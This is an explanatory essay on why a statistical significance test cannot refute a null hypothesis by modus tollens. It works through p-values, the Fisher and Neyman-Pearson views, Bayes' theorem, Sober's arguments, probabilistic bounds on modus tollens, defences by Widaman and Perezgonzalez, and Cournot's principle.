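# Why a significance test cannot refute a hypothesis by modus tollens, and what Bayesian methods offer instead

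## What do a significance test and modus tollens each establish?

A significance test measures how well a set of data fits a statistical hypothesis. The hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, for example that a drug does nothing or that two groups do not differ. The researcher assumes the hypothesis is true, calculates the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and rejects the hypothesis if that probability is low, by convention 5% or less.

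Many researchers draw a further conclusion from a significant result. They reason that if the drug did nothing, data like these would be very improbable; these data occurred; so the drug does something, or at least probably does. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, thought researchers make this error because they want to know how probable the hypothesis is given the data. The test tells them how probable the data are given the hypothesis, and out of desperation they treat this as the probability they wanted.

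The reasoning only superficially resembles modus tollens, a valid argument form known since antiquity, but the resemblance also makes it seem logical.

### What modus tollens proves

Modus tollens has two premises and a conclusion:

- If A, then B.
- B is false.
- Therefore A is false.

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. To check that modus tollens is valid, suppose A is true. Then B is true by the first premise, but B is false by the second, so A cannot be true. We can also check this by listing the four combinations in which A and B can be true or false. The first premise rules out the combination in which A is true and B is false, and the second rules out both combinations in which B is true. In the only remaining combination, A and B are both false.

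*Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Furia, Feldt and Torkar, 2018) gives an everyday example of modus tollens. If a man lives in Switzerland, he is not the King of Sweden. This man is the King of Sweden, so he does not live in Switzerland. Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, and no further fact about the king can weaken it.

Data can sometimes refute a statistical hypothesis by modus tollens. Cohen describes a colleague who believes that a rare disease does not exist at all in a certain population. The colleague examines 30 people, finds one case, and asks which significance test to use. He doesn't need one, because if the disease were absent from the population, no sample could contain a case. This sample contains one, so if the diagnosis is correct, the hypothesis is false.

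Karl Pearson, who devised the chi-squared test, held that a statistician could call a hypothesis false only if the data included something the hypothesis made impossible. Otherwise, one could only say that the hypothesis fit badly and look for a better one. He made this argument in letters published in *Nature* in 1935 and reprinted in *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994).

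Most hypotheses that researchers test don't rule out any result. A fair coin, for example, has about a one in 10^30 chance of landing heads a hundred times in a row. The premise "if A, then this result cannot happen" is therefore false for these hypotheses. The researcher has to replace "cannot happen" with "will probably not happen", which makes the argument invalid.

### The parts of a significance test

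The *null hypothesis*, or H0, is the statistical hypothesis under test. The British statistician R. A. Fisher, who gave significance testing its modern form, introduced the phrase in 1935 while describing an experiment on a woman who believed she could taste how her tea had been prepared. His null hypothesis was that her answers were random. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* quotes him as saying that such a hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". The null is often that an effect is exactly zero, but it need not be. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, mentions drug researchers who test whether side effects stay below a tolerable level.

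A *test statistic* is a number computed from the data that measures how far the data depart from what the null predicts. Researchers must be able to calculate the probabilities of its possible values assuming the null is true. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

That "if" covers the null and every other assumption in the calculation, including that the trials are independent, that the sampling was random, and that the researcher would have reported the result whatever the p-value. When one of these other assumptions fails, the p-value can be small even though the null is true.

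The *significance level*, written α, is the threshold, often 0.05, at or below which a p-value leads to rejection. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*. A test with a significance level of 0.05 produces this error in at most 5% of the cases in which the null is true, which does not mean that at most 5% of rejections are errors. Failing to reject a false null is a *Type II error*. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null when a particular alternative is true, so it can't be calculated until that alternative is specified. A test based on a hundred tosses will almost certainly reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if the coin lands heads 90% of the time, but if it lands heads 51% of the time, the test will reject that hypothesis hardly more often than it would for a fair coin.

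### Sixty-one successes in a hundred trials

In an invented example, 100 independent trials produce 61 successes, and the null hypothesis is that the success rate is 0.5. Real studies produce data of the same form. *Topic2 lecture*, a course handout from the University of Helsinki, uses 100 pairs of twins in which only one twin has psoriasis, and the data are the number of pairs in which that twin has the higher body-mass index.

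The test statistic is the number of successes. If the null is true, every sequence of 100 successes and failures is equally probable, so the probability of exactly k successes is the number of sequences that contain k successes, divided by the number of all sequences:

P(k successes | H0) = C(100, k) / 2^100

Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of successes is 50, and the observed number is 11 higher. If the researcher had no reason beforehand to look only for a high rate, a result 11 below 50 would have been just as extreme. The results "at least as extreme" are therefore 61 or more successes and 39 or fewer.

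For the upper group one adds up the formula's values from k = 61 to k = 100. They begin 0.0071, 0.0045, 0.0027, 0.0016 and shrink quickly, and their sum is 0.0176. The lower group has the same probability, because at a rate of 0.5 successes and failures are interchangeable. So

p = 2 × 0.0176 = 0.0352

or about 0.035. (A quick check uses the standard deviation, which is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result is 2.2 standard deviations from the prediction, and the bell curve, with the usual correction for counts being whole numbers, gives 0.036.)

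Since 0.035 is below 0.05, the researcher rejects the null at the conventional level. With 60 successes, the p-value would have been 0.057, and the researcher would not have rejected it.

### Three meanings of "reject"

What has the researcher done by rejecting the null? The founders of the method gave two incompatible answers, and most textbooks give a third.

Fisher treated the p-value as a graded measure of evidence against the null. A small p-value meant that either the null was false or something rare had happened. In the 1920s he proposed 0.05 as a filter for results that deserved a second look, but he did not think that one result below it settled much. His 1926 condition for calling a fact established, quoted in the blog post *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), was that a properly designed experiment "rarely fails to give this level of significance".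 By 1956, as Ting recounts, he was insisting that no scientist uses one fixed level in all circumstances. If a result was above the threshold, he thought researchers should suspend judgement rather than accept the null.

Fisher's language invited the deductive reading. He wrote of "disproving" the null, and in a 1935 letter to *Nature* he said that tests can invalidate hypotheses in so far as the data have "contradicted" them. But he knew that a test does not produce a contradiction in the strict sense. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) credits him and his more careful followers with seeing that a very improbable hypothesis is not the same as a false one. In a 1955 letter, which Inman quotes, he wrote that a test leads to "a change in the investigator's attitude toward the hypothesis", and he denied that it leads to any probability statement about the real world. He did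 not say how large the change is, and the p-value alone does not determine it.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, wanted to avoid relying on attitudes. Their paper *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) begins with the inference at issue here. The usual method, they wrote, was to calculate the probability of some feature of the data if the hypothesis were true, and to treat a very small value as a sign that the hypothesis was probably false. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that any such test could be reliable. They agreed, holding that no test based on probability "can by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis.

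Neyman and Pearson proposed a rule of behaviour. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a boundary, then rejects the hypothesis if the test statistic falls beyond it and accepts it otherwise. The rule doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. But someone who always follows it will reject true hypotheses no more often than, say, once in a hundred times, and with a well-chosen boundary will also reject false ones often enough. Neyman and Pearson compared the two kinds of error to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They could show mathematically how to control both risks, but they left the investigator to decide how to balance them.

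The running data illustrate how much the two views differ. A researcher following Neyman and Pearson, with a 5% limit on Type I errors, would decide in advance to reject the null at 61 or more successes, or at 39 or fewer. If the true rate is 0.5, this rule rejects in 3.5% of repetitions. That figure equals the p-value only because the observed count, 61, is on the boundary. With 70 successes, the p-value would have been about 0.00008, and Fisher would have seen far stronger evidence against the null, but the rule's error rate and the decision would have been the same.

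Fisher and Neyman never settled their dispute over tests. Fisher complained in 1955 that mathematicians without experience of natural science had mistaken his tests for "some kind of acceptance procedure". Neyman replied in 1956 that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternatives to the hypothesis being tested. The blog post *R.A. Fisher* (2017) reproduces both men's summaries.

By then textbook writers had begun to merge the two theories, mostly without mentioning that there were two. Schneider (2014), in *Null hypothesis significance tests*, dates the blending from the 1940s. The result was *null-hypothesis significance testing* (NHST), the common practice of rejecting the null when the p-value is at or below the significance level. NHST takes the single null hypothesis and the p-value from Fisher, and the fixed threshold and the vocabulary of errors from Neyman and Pearson.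 Its users grade results as "significant" below 0.05 and "highly significant" below 0.01, as though the p-value were both a measure of evidence and an error rate. This mixed reading makes it easy to interpret p = 0.035 as "there is a 3.5% chance that rejecting the null was a mistake", which neither of the original theories supports.

Ting thinks that the mixture spread because anyone could apply it without much judgement or context, which suited universities as they expanded fast after the Second World War. This explanation is about institutions, so it would hold whether or not the mixture had a coherent meaning.

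### Turning the probability around

The sentence about a 3.5% chance of a mistake concerns the probability of the null given the data. The p-value is a probability that runs in the other direction. To keep the two apart one needs the notion of *conditional probability*. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the cases in which B holds that are also cases of A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

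There are thus two ways to write the probability that a hypothesis H is true and the data D occur. It is P(H | D) × P(D), and it is also P(D | H) × P(H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(D) gives *Bayes' theorem*:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under the hypothesis, considered as a function of the hypothesis. P(H | D) is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. The term P(D) is the overall probability of the data, whether H is true or not:

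P(D) = P(D | H) × P(H) + P(D | not H) × P(not H)

Furia and colleagues use a small example to show how far P(D | H) and P(H | D) can differ. A static analyser inspects a program for faults without running it. Suppose one looks for overflow errors, which occur when a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it. It passes 99% of the programs that are free of these errors and flags 99% of those that have them. Suppose also that only 1% of programs are free of them. If the analyser passes a program, the probability that the program is free of overflow errors is then only 50%.

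If the tool checks 10,000 programs, of which 100 are sound, it passes 99 of the sound ones. It also wrongly passes 1% of the 9,900 faulty ones, which is another 99. A sound program therefore has a 99% probability of passing, but a program that passes has a 50% probability of being sound, because 99 of the 198 that pass are sound.

The example is closer to a significance test if the null hypothesis is "this program is faulty." A pass would have a probability of only 0.01 if the null were true, so a test at the 0.05 level would reject the null. Yet the null's posterior probability is one half. If half of all programs were sound, the same pass from the same tool would lower the probability of a fault to 1%, and anyone who confused the two conditional probabilities would get the right number by luck. The two situations differ only in the prior, which the p-value contains no information about.

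For the analyser, we could get a prior by counting how many programs are sound, but we can't get a prior for whether a given drug works by counting. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson all refused to base their tests on a prior for this sort of hypothesis. Without a prior, Bayes' theorem yields no posterior.

### From a small p-value to a true theory

A researcher who reports the 61 successes may pass through four statements, often within a single paragraph:

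1. The p-value is small (0.035).
2. The null hypothesis of a 0.5 success rate is rejected.
3. The success rate is not 0.5, or probably not.
4. The theory that predicted a different rate is right.

The test gives only a p-value and, once someone has chosen a significance level, a rejection of the null hypothesis. To conclude with certainty that the rate is not 0.5, one would need a null hypothesis under which 61 successes were impossible. Concluding that the rate is probably not 0.5 would require a prior and the probability of the data if the null is false, which the p-value does not include. Even showing that the rate is not 0.5 would not establish the theory, because many other things could move the rate away from one half.

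Part of the trouble is that "reject" means "deny" in ordinary English, so a reader can go from rejecting the hypothesis to concluding that "the rate is not 0.5" without noticing a step. Surveys suggest that most readers do. The psychologist Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a test result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it, including that one had found the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions* (2026) reports that 97% of them accepted at least one statement. A list of only false statements may lead people to agree with something, but 87% of 53 students still accepted at least one after Falk and Greenbaum added the option "none of the statements is correct" and gave them a critical article to read. At six German universities, even among those who taught methodology, 80% accepted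 at least one.

The largest collection of such evidence is a review by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, which covers 55 studies and more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. They found the same misreadings in every group, including statisticians. They did not pool the results into one rate because the questions and respondents differed too much between surveys, and a few surveys had incorrect answer keys.

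## Why does modus tollens fail when "cannot happen" becomes "probably will not happen"?

A researcher who goes from a small p-value to an improbable null hypothesis is using *probabilistic modus tollens*. Next to the valid argument it looks like this:

| Modus tollens | Probabilistic modus tollens |
|---|---|
| If the null is true, this result cannot occur. | If the null is true, this result will probably not occur. |
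| This result occurred. | This result occurred. |
| Therefore the null is false. | Therefore the null is probably false. |

The word "probably" appears in both the premise and the conclusion, so the conclusion looks no stronger than the premises. Cohen found this reasoning implicit in many psychology journal articles and explicit in some textbooks. He called it "the illusion of attaining improbability", a name he took from Falk and Greenbaum.

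### The member of Congress

The psychologists Pollard and Richardson, in *On the Probability of Making Type I Errors* (1987), suggested a substitution that would expose the fault, and left readers to carry it out. Cohen did so seven years later:

- If someone is an American, he probably does not sit in Congress.
- This man sits in Congress.
- Therefore he is probably not an American.

Congress has 535 voting members and there are roughly 340 million Americans, so fewer than two Americans in a million are members. The 0.05 level used in a significance test is about 30,000 times larger than that probability. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is certainly false because only citizens can be members of Congress.

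Removing "probably" makes the argument valid again, but it also makes the premise false, because some Americans are in Congress. The strict version works for Martians because no Martian is in Congress. A null hypothesis such as a success rate of 0.5 is like the American case, because 61 successes in 100 trials are rare at that rate but do happen.

One case with true premises and a false conclusion shows that a form of argument is invalid. So no p-value, however small, is enough by itself to make the null improbable. But the example doesn't show that the null usually remains probable after a significant result. Cortina and Dunlap (1997), in *On the Logic and Purpose of Significance Testing*, answered Cohen that in many situations a low probability of the data given the null does go with a low probability of the null given the data. Both sides can be right, because an invalid argument may still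 have a true conclusion. In that case, the conclusion is true for reasons other than the argument's form, and a researcher who relies on the form has not checked whether those reasons apply.

Hosni and Landes (2025), in *What Follows from all that Data?*, imagine a friendly dice game in which the first player to roll three ones wins. One player does it on the first try, which has a probability of one in 216, and then does it again in the next round. Two such wins in a row have a probability of one in 46,656, and Hosni and Landes think it reasonable by then to suspect the dice. Yet that probability is more than ten times larger than an American's chance of being in Congress, so a low probability alone can't explain why it is sensible to suspect the dice but absurd to conclude that a member of Congress is probably not American. The difference may be that loaded dice would make repeated triple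 ones likely, whereas being a foreigner would make a seat in Congress impossible.

### Accurate theories make long records improbable

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, thinks that no threshold, however strict, would make the argument work. In his first example, someone draws the seven of hearts from a deck that is supposed to be normal. The probability of drawing that card from a normal deck is 1/52, or about 0.02, yet nobody concludes that the deck is probably rigged.

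This is obvious with cards, but Sober thinks it feels less obvious as the probabilities get smaller. The biologist Richard Dawkins once proposed a limit on how much luck a theory of the origin of life may assume. He estimated that there are at most 100 billion billion suitable planets, and he would reject any theory that gave life on Earth a probability below one in that number. Sober replies that the share of planets with life is at best a guide to the average probability across planets. Life may have arisen on Earth even though its probability there was below average.

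Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, argued against evolution in a similar way. He wrote that natural selection cannot build certain biochemical systems, but also, on the same page, that more complex systems are merely harder for it to build. The existence of these systems would refute the theory if natural selection could not build them, but if it were only unlikely to build them, their existence would not by itself make the theory improbable.

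Sober's general reason is that probabilities multiply. Suppose a theory gives each of 500 independent predictions a probability of 99%, and all 500 come true. The probability of that happening is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Anyone who rejects theories because they made the data improbable would have to reject this one, even though all its predictions were correct.

Sober uses a roulette wheel on which double zero has a probability of 1/38. In 3,800 spins it comes up 100 times, exactly as often as one would expect. The probability of the particular sequence is nevertheless

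(1/38)^100 × (37/38)^3700

which is less than one in 10^200. A sequence of 3,800 spins without a single double zero would have a probability of about one in 10^44. That is vastly higher, although it would give the casino a far better reason to inspect the wheel.

Sober argues that we have to use all the evidence, not just the part that a theory makes probable. Otherwise we could protect any theory by describing the data vaguely enough. He therefore rejects the reply that nobody tests a wheel on the exact sequence, even though the theory makes a count near 100 very probable (it will be between 80 and 120 about 96% of the time) and the count was 100.

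If roulette spins are independent and the rate of double zeros is constant, all sequences with 100 double zeros are equally probable, whatever the rate is. The order then contains no information about the rate, so a statistician can keep only the count. But the count is a good summary only because the rival hypotheses are other constant rates. If the rival were a wheel that produced double zero on every 38th spin, the order would matter a great deal. So even the choice of what to count depends on which other hypotheses might be true, and probabilistic modus tollens has no premise about them.

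### Why modus ponens does have a probabilistic form

*Modus ponens* is the argument "if A then B; A; therefore B". Sober illustrates its probabilistic form with an honest friend with good eyesight who reports where a roulette ball landed. If the friend reports double zero, then the ball very probably landed there. The friend reports double zero, so the ball very probably did land there, even though the probability before the report was only 1/38.

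For this to work, the report has to be everything relevant that the listener has learned, and the listener has to update by *conditionalization*, which means setting each claim's new probability to its old probability given the evidence. After learning A, the new probability of B is then the old P(B | A), which is high by assumption.

With modus tollens the listener learns that B is false. The new probability of A is then the old P(A | not B), but the premise was about P(B | A). Write x for P(B | A), and q for P(not B | not A), the probability that B fails if A is false. Bayes' theorem gives

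P(A | not B) = (1 − x) P(A) / [(1 − x) P(A) + q (1 − P(A))]

The premise fixes x, but not q or the prior P(A). If x is exactly 1, the numerator is zero and A is certainly false (unless q is also zero, in which case B could not have failed). If x is 0.999999 and q is zero, A is certainly true, as in the case of the American in Congress. Other values of q and P(A) can give A any probability in between. When x drops even slightly below 1, modus tollens goes from proving A false to supporting no conclusion about how probable A is, a change Sober calls a "radical discontinuity". Modus ponens supports its conclusion only a little less when its conditional premise becomes slightly less certain.

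Many people miss this. In a long review of the controversy over significance tests, Nickerson notes that their mistake resembles a familiar error in ordinary logic, which is to take "if P then Q" to mean "if Q then P" as well. The resemblance doesn't explain why people make the mistake, but it suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to statistics.

Any invalid argument becomes valid if one adds enough premises. Sober works out what would do for this one. Let O be the observation and H the hypothesis that made it improbable. The missing premise is that H was, beforehand, no more probable than O:

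P(H) ≤ P(O)

By Bayes' theorem, P(H | O) is P(O | H) multiplied by P(H)/P(O). If P(H)/P(O) is at most 1, then P(H | O) is no larger than P(O | H). In that case, if O had a 5% probability under H, then H has at most a 5% probability after O is observed.

This premise is hard to satisfy. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a significant result if the null is true, and O is "the result is significant". If a researcher gives the null a prior of one half, the test satisfies the premise only if its power is at least 0.95. If the prior is above about 0.51, no test at that level satisfies it, even with perfect power. A weaker premise would be enough for a researcher who only wanted to show that the null is less probable than not. Either way, the argument requires a prior and the power of the test.

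### Is an improbable result at least evidence against the hypothesis?

One could make the weaker claim that an improbable result lowers the probability of the hypothesis, even if it doesn't make the hypothesis improbable.

Sober refutes this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man sends his valet to fetch one of his urns, and wants to test the hypothesis that 2% of the balls in it are white. He draws one ball and it is white, which had a probability of only 2% under the hypothesis. But the man owns just two urns, and in the other one only 0.0001% of the balls are white, so a white ball is 20,000 times as probable from the 2% urn. If the valet was equally likely to bring either urn, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 50% to 99.995%.

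Fisher's remark that either something rare has happened or the hypothesis is false is also true here, but it doesn't help us tell which urn the valet brought, because something rare happened in either case.

A result lowers the probability of a hypothesis exactly when the result is less probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This follows from Bayes' theorem, since P(H | O)/P(H) equals P(O | H)/P(O). Sober concludes that evidence involves an observation, a hypothesis and a rival, except when a hypothesis rules the observation out altogether and ordinary modus tollens is enough. For other cases he adopts the *law of likelihood*, on which an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, however low the two probabilities are.

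A significance test can run into the urn problem even if it is well designed and its designer has considered an alternative. *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* describes a test with a 5% Type I error rate and a power of 1 that can reject the null on data ten times more probable under the null than under the alternative. Suppose that the null gives outcome 2 a probability of 0.04 and outcome 3 a probability of 0.01, while the alternative gives them 0.004 and 0.996. A researcher who rejects the null at either outcome wrongly rejects it 5% of the time when it is true and always rejects it when the alternative is true, so no 5% test does better. But if the outcome is 2, the researcher rejects the null even though the data favour it.

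The law of likelihood has an awkward consequence of its own, which the blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) illustrates with an example from Royall's book. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. A trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would have made this certain, so by the law the card favours the trick deck over a normal one by a factor of 52. Any other card would have equally favoured a trick deck made up of that card. Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck over the normal one, but said that someone can still disbelieve in the trick deck without contradicting the evidence.

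The complaint is fair against anyone who chooses the rival hypothesis after seeing the card. If we instead ask beforehand whether the deck is a trick deck, and consider each of the 52 kinds equally likely, the ace of diamonds has a probability of 1/52 whether the deck is a trick deck or a normal one. Drawing it is then not evidence for either. Comparing hypotheses can therefore mislead us if we compare the wrong ones. Probabilistic modus tollens is worse, because it would have us reject the hypothesis that the deck is normal whatever card we drew.

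### What it would take to turn a test into modus tollens

The logicians Hosni and Landes write out the usual reasoning in five steps: (1) The data have occurred. (2) If the null were true, data at least this improbable would be very improbable. (3) So either something very improbable has happened or we reject the null. (4) Very improbable things do not happen. (5) So we reject the null. They find that this reasoning fits the form "the null implies that these data do not occur; they occurred; so the null is false" only if one makes three assumptions.

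One mistake is to drop "at least this improbable" from the second step, because the probability of the exact result can be much smaller than the p-value. At a rate of 0.5, the probability of exactly 61 successes in 100 trials is 0.0071, but the p-value is 0.035, about five times as large. The gap is wider for exactly 150 successes in 300 trials. The probability of that result at a rate of 0.5 is 0.046, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though no other rate makes it more probable. Its p-value is 1, because 150 is the expected count and every possible count is at least as far from expectation.

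The argument also assumes that "if" in a significance test is the "if" of elementary logic. In elementary logic, "if H then not D" is true whenever H is false or D is false. Its probability is therefore 1 − P(H and D), which generally differs from the conditional probability P(not D | H). Suppose H has a probability of 0.01 and would make D 90% probable. The logician's "if H then not D" then has a probability of 0.991 because H is so improbable, while P(not D | H) is only 0.1. Hosni and Landes think working scientists easily miss this difference because "the probability of the data given the null" and "the probability that the null implies the data" sound so alike in ordinary language.

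The logician's "if" creates a further problem once the data come in. When D is known to be true, "H is false or D is false" can be true only if H is false. The premise is then equivalent to the conclusion, and its probability before the data is no guide to its probability afterward.

The remaining assumption is that events of small probability do not happen, a principle that goes back to Cournot and has had serious defenders. Hosni and Landes doubt that logic can settle how small a probability must be before one may neglect it, though they don't call the principle untenable.

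They conclude more broadly that a statistical argument is not valid just because it resembles a valid deductive one. Conversely, an argument that is invalid in deductive logic can resemble a sound probabilistic one. "If A then B; B; therefore A" is a deductive fallacy, but if A implies B, and B was not already certain, learning B makes A more probable, provided that A had a nonzero probability to begin with. The mathematician George Pólya called this the fundamental pattern of inductive reasoning. For the Congress example, they suggest concluding instead that the man who sits in Congress is not a typical American.

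### What probability theory does allow

Uncertain premises still limit the probability of the conclusion of modus tollens. *Modus Tollens Probabilized* (Wagner, 2004) derives the limit, and *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2006) gives a version for premises whose probabilities are known only within a range. The derivation needs only the rule that the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen.

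Let P(B | A) = x, with x between 0 and 1, and let P(not B) = y. Write a for P(A), and q again for P(not B | not A), about which we assume nothing. B can fail when A is true and when A is false, so

y = a(1 − x) + (1 − a)q

The last term cannot be negative. Therefore a(1 − x) is at most y, and a is at most y/(1 − x).

B can also hold in both cases, so

1 − y = ax + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Again the last term cannot be negative. Therefore ax is at most 1 − y, and a is at most (1 − y)/x.

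Since P(not A) = 1 − a, each ceiling on a gives a floor for P(not A), and the higher floor counts:

P(not A) ≥ the larger of (1 − x − y)/(1 − x) and (x + y − 1)/x

The lower bound on P(not A) cannot be raised without more information, because P(not A) equals (1 − x − y)/(1 − x) when q is 0 and (x + y − 1)/x when q is 1. P(not A) has no upper bound below 1.

For a significance test, let A be the null hypothesis and B "the result is not significant". With a Type I error rate of exactly 5%, x is 0.95. y is the probability of a significant result, judged before anyone has seen the data.

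| Probability of a significant result (y) | Lowest possible probability that the null is false | Highest possible probability that the null is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A researcher who thinks a significant result 80% probable must already think the null at least 79% likely to be false, because a true null would seldom produce such a result. The same reasoning explains the top row. A true null would produce significant results 5% of the time, so someone who expects them only 1% of the time can't be confident of the null either. At 5% there is no useful bound, because someone certain that the null was true would expect the same rate.

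The formula applies to what a researcher may consistently believe before the result is known. If the researcher instead waits for a significant result, sets y to 1 and keeps x at 0.95, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the null is false. Every rejection would then prove the null false, even though a 5% test is bound to reject some true nulls.

The mistake is to keep the old value of x after seeing the result. Once the researcher knows that the result is significant, the probability of "not significant" is zero, both overall and given the null. So x is now 0 and y is 1. The condition that ax is at most 1 − y becomes 0 ≤ 0, and the condition that a(1 − x) is at most y becomes a ≤ 1. Both hold whatever the probability of the null is. In modus ponens, learning A doesn't change P(B | A), so the argument still holds once A is known.

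For example, a researcher could ignore the data, roll a fair twenty-sided die, and reject the null hypothesis if it lands on 20. If the null is true, the die will probably not land on 20. When it does, the researcher has premises as strong as those of any test at the 5% level, but the roll has not changed the probability that the null is true.

The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic for probable premises in which modus tollens is valid, because the uncertainty of its conclusion never exceeds the combined uncertainty of its premises. The bound above is consistent with this. But van Rooij and Mirabile (2022), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Entailment*, argue that modus tollens fails when the denial of B is new information. In one example, a mother believes that if her daughter Lucy does well in an interview at a bank, the bank will hire her. She then hears that Lucy didn't get the job. She needn't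 conclude that the interview went badly, since there may have been many strong candidates.

Van Rooij and Mirabile gave 159 people stories of this kind. Some judged modus tollens and others a different pattern of inference, and between 70% and 87% rejected the arguments they saw. The result doesn't show why. Some may have accepted the form of the argument but stopped believing the conditional when they heard the news, an explanation that van Rooij and Mirabile acknowledge but don't favour. That reaction would be partly right for a significance test, since x does fall to zero.

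### Widaman's defence

The psychologist Keith Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, thinks that the Congress example misrepresents what researchers do. In his view they never argue that if their theory is correct, they will *probably* see a certain pattern. They argue that they will see it. The uncertainty comes in afterwards, when they judge whether the pattern has really appeared or is a fluke. So he keeps the conditional premise free of "probably" and puts the uncertainty into the other one:

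- If the null is true, the predicted outcome will not occur.
- The predicted outcome probably did occur.
- Therefore the null is very unlikely.

His example reverses the Congress case. If a person is a member of Congress, he is an American. A stranger wearing a congressional lapel pin shows a passport that looks forged, so he is probably not an American. Therefore, he is probably not a member of Congress.

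This form is valid. When x is 1, the condition ax ≤ 1 − y becomes a ≤ 1 − y, so A is at least as likely to be false as B is. If the stranger is 90% likely not to be an American, he is at least 90% likely not to be in Congress. The inference still holds after new evidence, because learning more about the passport does not change the rule that members must be citizens. Widaman is right that modus tollens can tolerate uncertainty about whether B is false.

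It is hard to find a significance test that fits modus tollens. If "the predicted outcome" means a significant result, the conditional premise is false, because a true null produces significant results at the test's Type I error rate, which is 3.5% in the running example. The other premise is not in doubt, because the researcher counted 61 successes.

If "the predicted outcome" instead means a real departure from a rate of 0.5, the conditional premise is trivially true, because a rate of 0.5 does not differ from 0.5. But the other premise is then that the rate probably does differ from 0.5, which is what the researcher set out to show. A p-value of 0.035 can't support that premise, because its calculation assumes that the null is true. Widaman's passport example avoids this problem only because anyone can judge whether a passport looks forged without knowing whether its owner is in Congress.

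Widaman adds a caveat that concedes much of this. He warns readers not to take his conclusion that the null is "very unlikely" as a statement about the probability of the null given the data, though it looks like one. The null is either true or false, he writes, so its probability is 1 or 0, and no study can justify a probability in between. He thinks a low p-value justifies rejecting the null as an account of the data. In a note, he also grants that examples like Cohen's screening test show how wrong it can be to assume that a rejected null is improbable.

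Perezgonzalez (2017), in *The logic of p-values*, defends the tests in nearly the same way. He makes a good point that the probabilistic version isn't really modus tollens, because its second premise doesn't deny anything. "This man sits in Congress" does not contradict "an American probably does not sit in Congress", which allows for improbable cases. In his own version, if the null is true, the p-value will not be below the significance level; it is below that level, so the null is not true. He insists that no step in this argument assigns a probability to the null.

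Perezgonzalez's conditional premise, read as a statement about the world, is false for the same reason as Widaman's. But he says that the contradiction depends only on the level of significance the researcher has chosen, and he quotes Fisher's remark that experimenters may be more or less exacting about how small a probability they require. That makes the premise closer to a decision to treat results beyond the threshold as though they were impossible under the null. The decision doesn't make them impossible, but it might still be a sensible policy if it seldom leads those who follow it into error.

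## Can the null be rejected soundly without giving it a probability?

Frequentist statisticians use probability only for how often something happens in repeated trials. A null hypothesis is not true in some trials and false in others, so for them it has no probability that data could lower. Spanos (2010) calls the probability of a hypothesis meaningless in frequentist testing. On this view, pointing out that a small p-value does not make the null improbable is no objection, since nobody should have drawn that conclusion. But frequentists do reject hypotheses, and they have to explain what justifies doing so.

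### A rare event or a false hypothesis

Fisher justified rejecting the null with a disjunction, a statement of the form "A or B". *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* quotes him as saying that either "an exceptionally rare event has occurred" or the null is not true.

This is sound. If the null is true, 61 successes belongs to a set of results whose total probability is only 0.035. If the null is false, the second half of the disjunction holds. The only gap is that the calculation also assumes independent trials and honest reporting. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, therefore list three explanations of a small p-value: the null is false, the test rests on a faulty assumption, or an extreme result occurred by chance.

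Fisher's disjunction is that either an exceptionally rare event has occurred or the hypothesis is false, but it doesn't settle which. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, accepts that the disjunction follows from the data but denies that we may then conclude that the hypothesis is false, or even reject it. Concluding that it is false also requires the premise that no exceptionally rare event has occurred.

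Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, would supply this premise. The principle is that events of very small probability do not happen. With it, the argument becomes valid without using the probability of the null.

The added premise is false at the 0.05 level, because true nulls produce such "rare" events in up to one test in twenty. Émile Borel, a French mathematician who defended the principle, thought people could neglect a probability of one in a million in everyday life. By that standard, a researcher with 100 trials would reject a rate of 0.5 only after seeing at least 75 successes or at most 25.

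Even a much lower threshold leads to the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance. If events that improbable do not happen, each ticket will lose, but one of them must win. The same problem arises with 100 trials, which have about 10^30 possible sequences of successes and failures. At a rate of 0.5 every sequence is equally improbable, and one of them must occur, so the principle that such improbable events do not happen would refute the null whatever the result.

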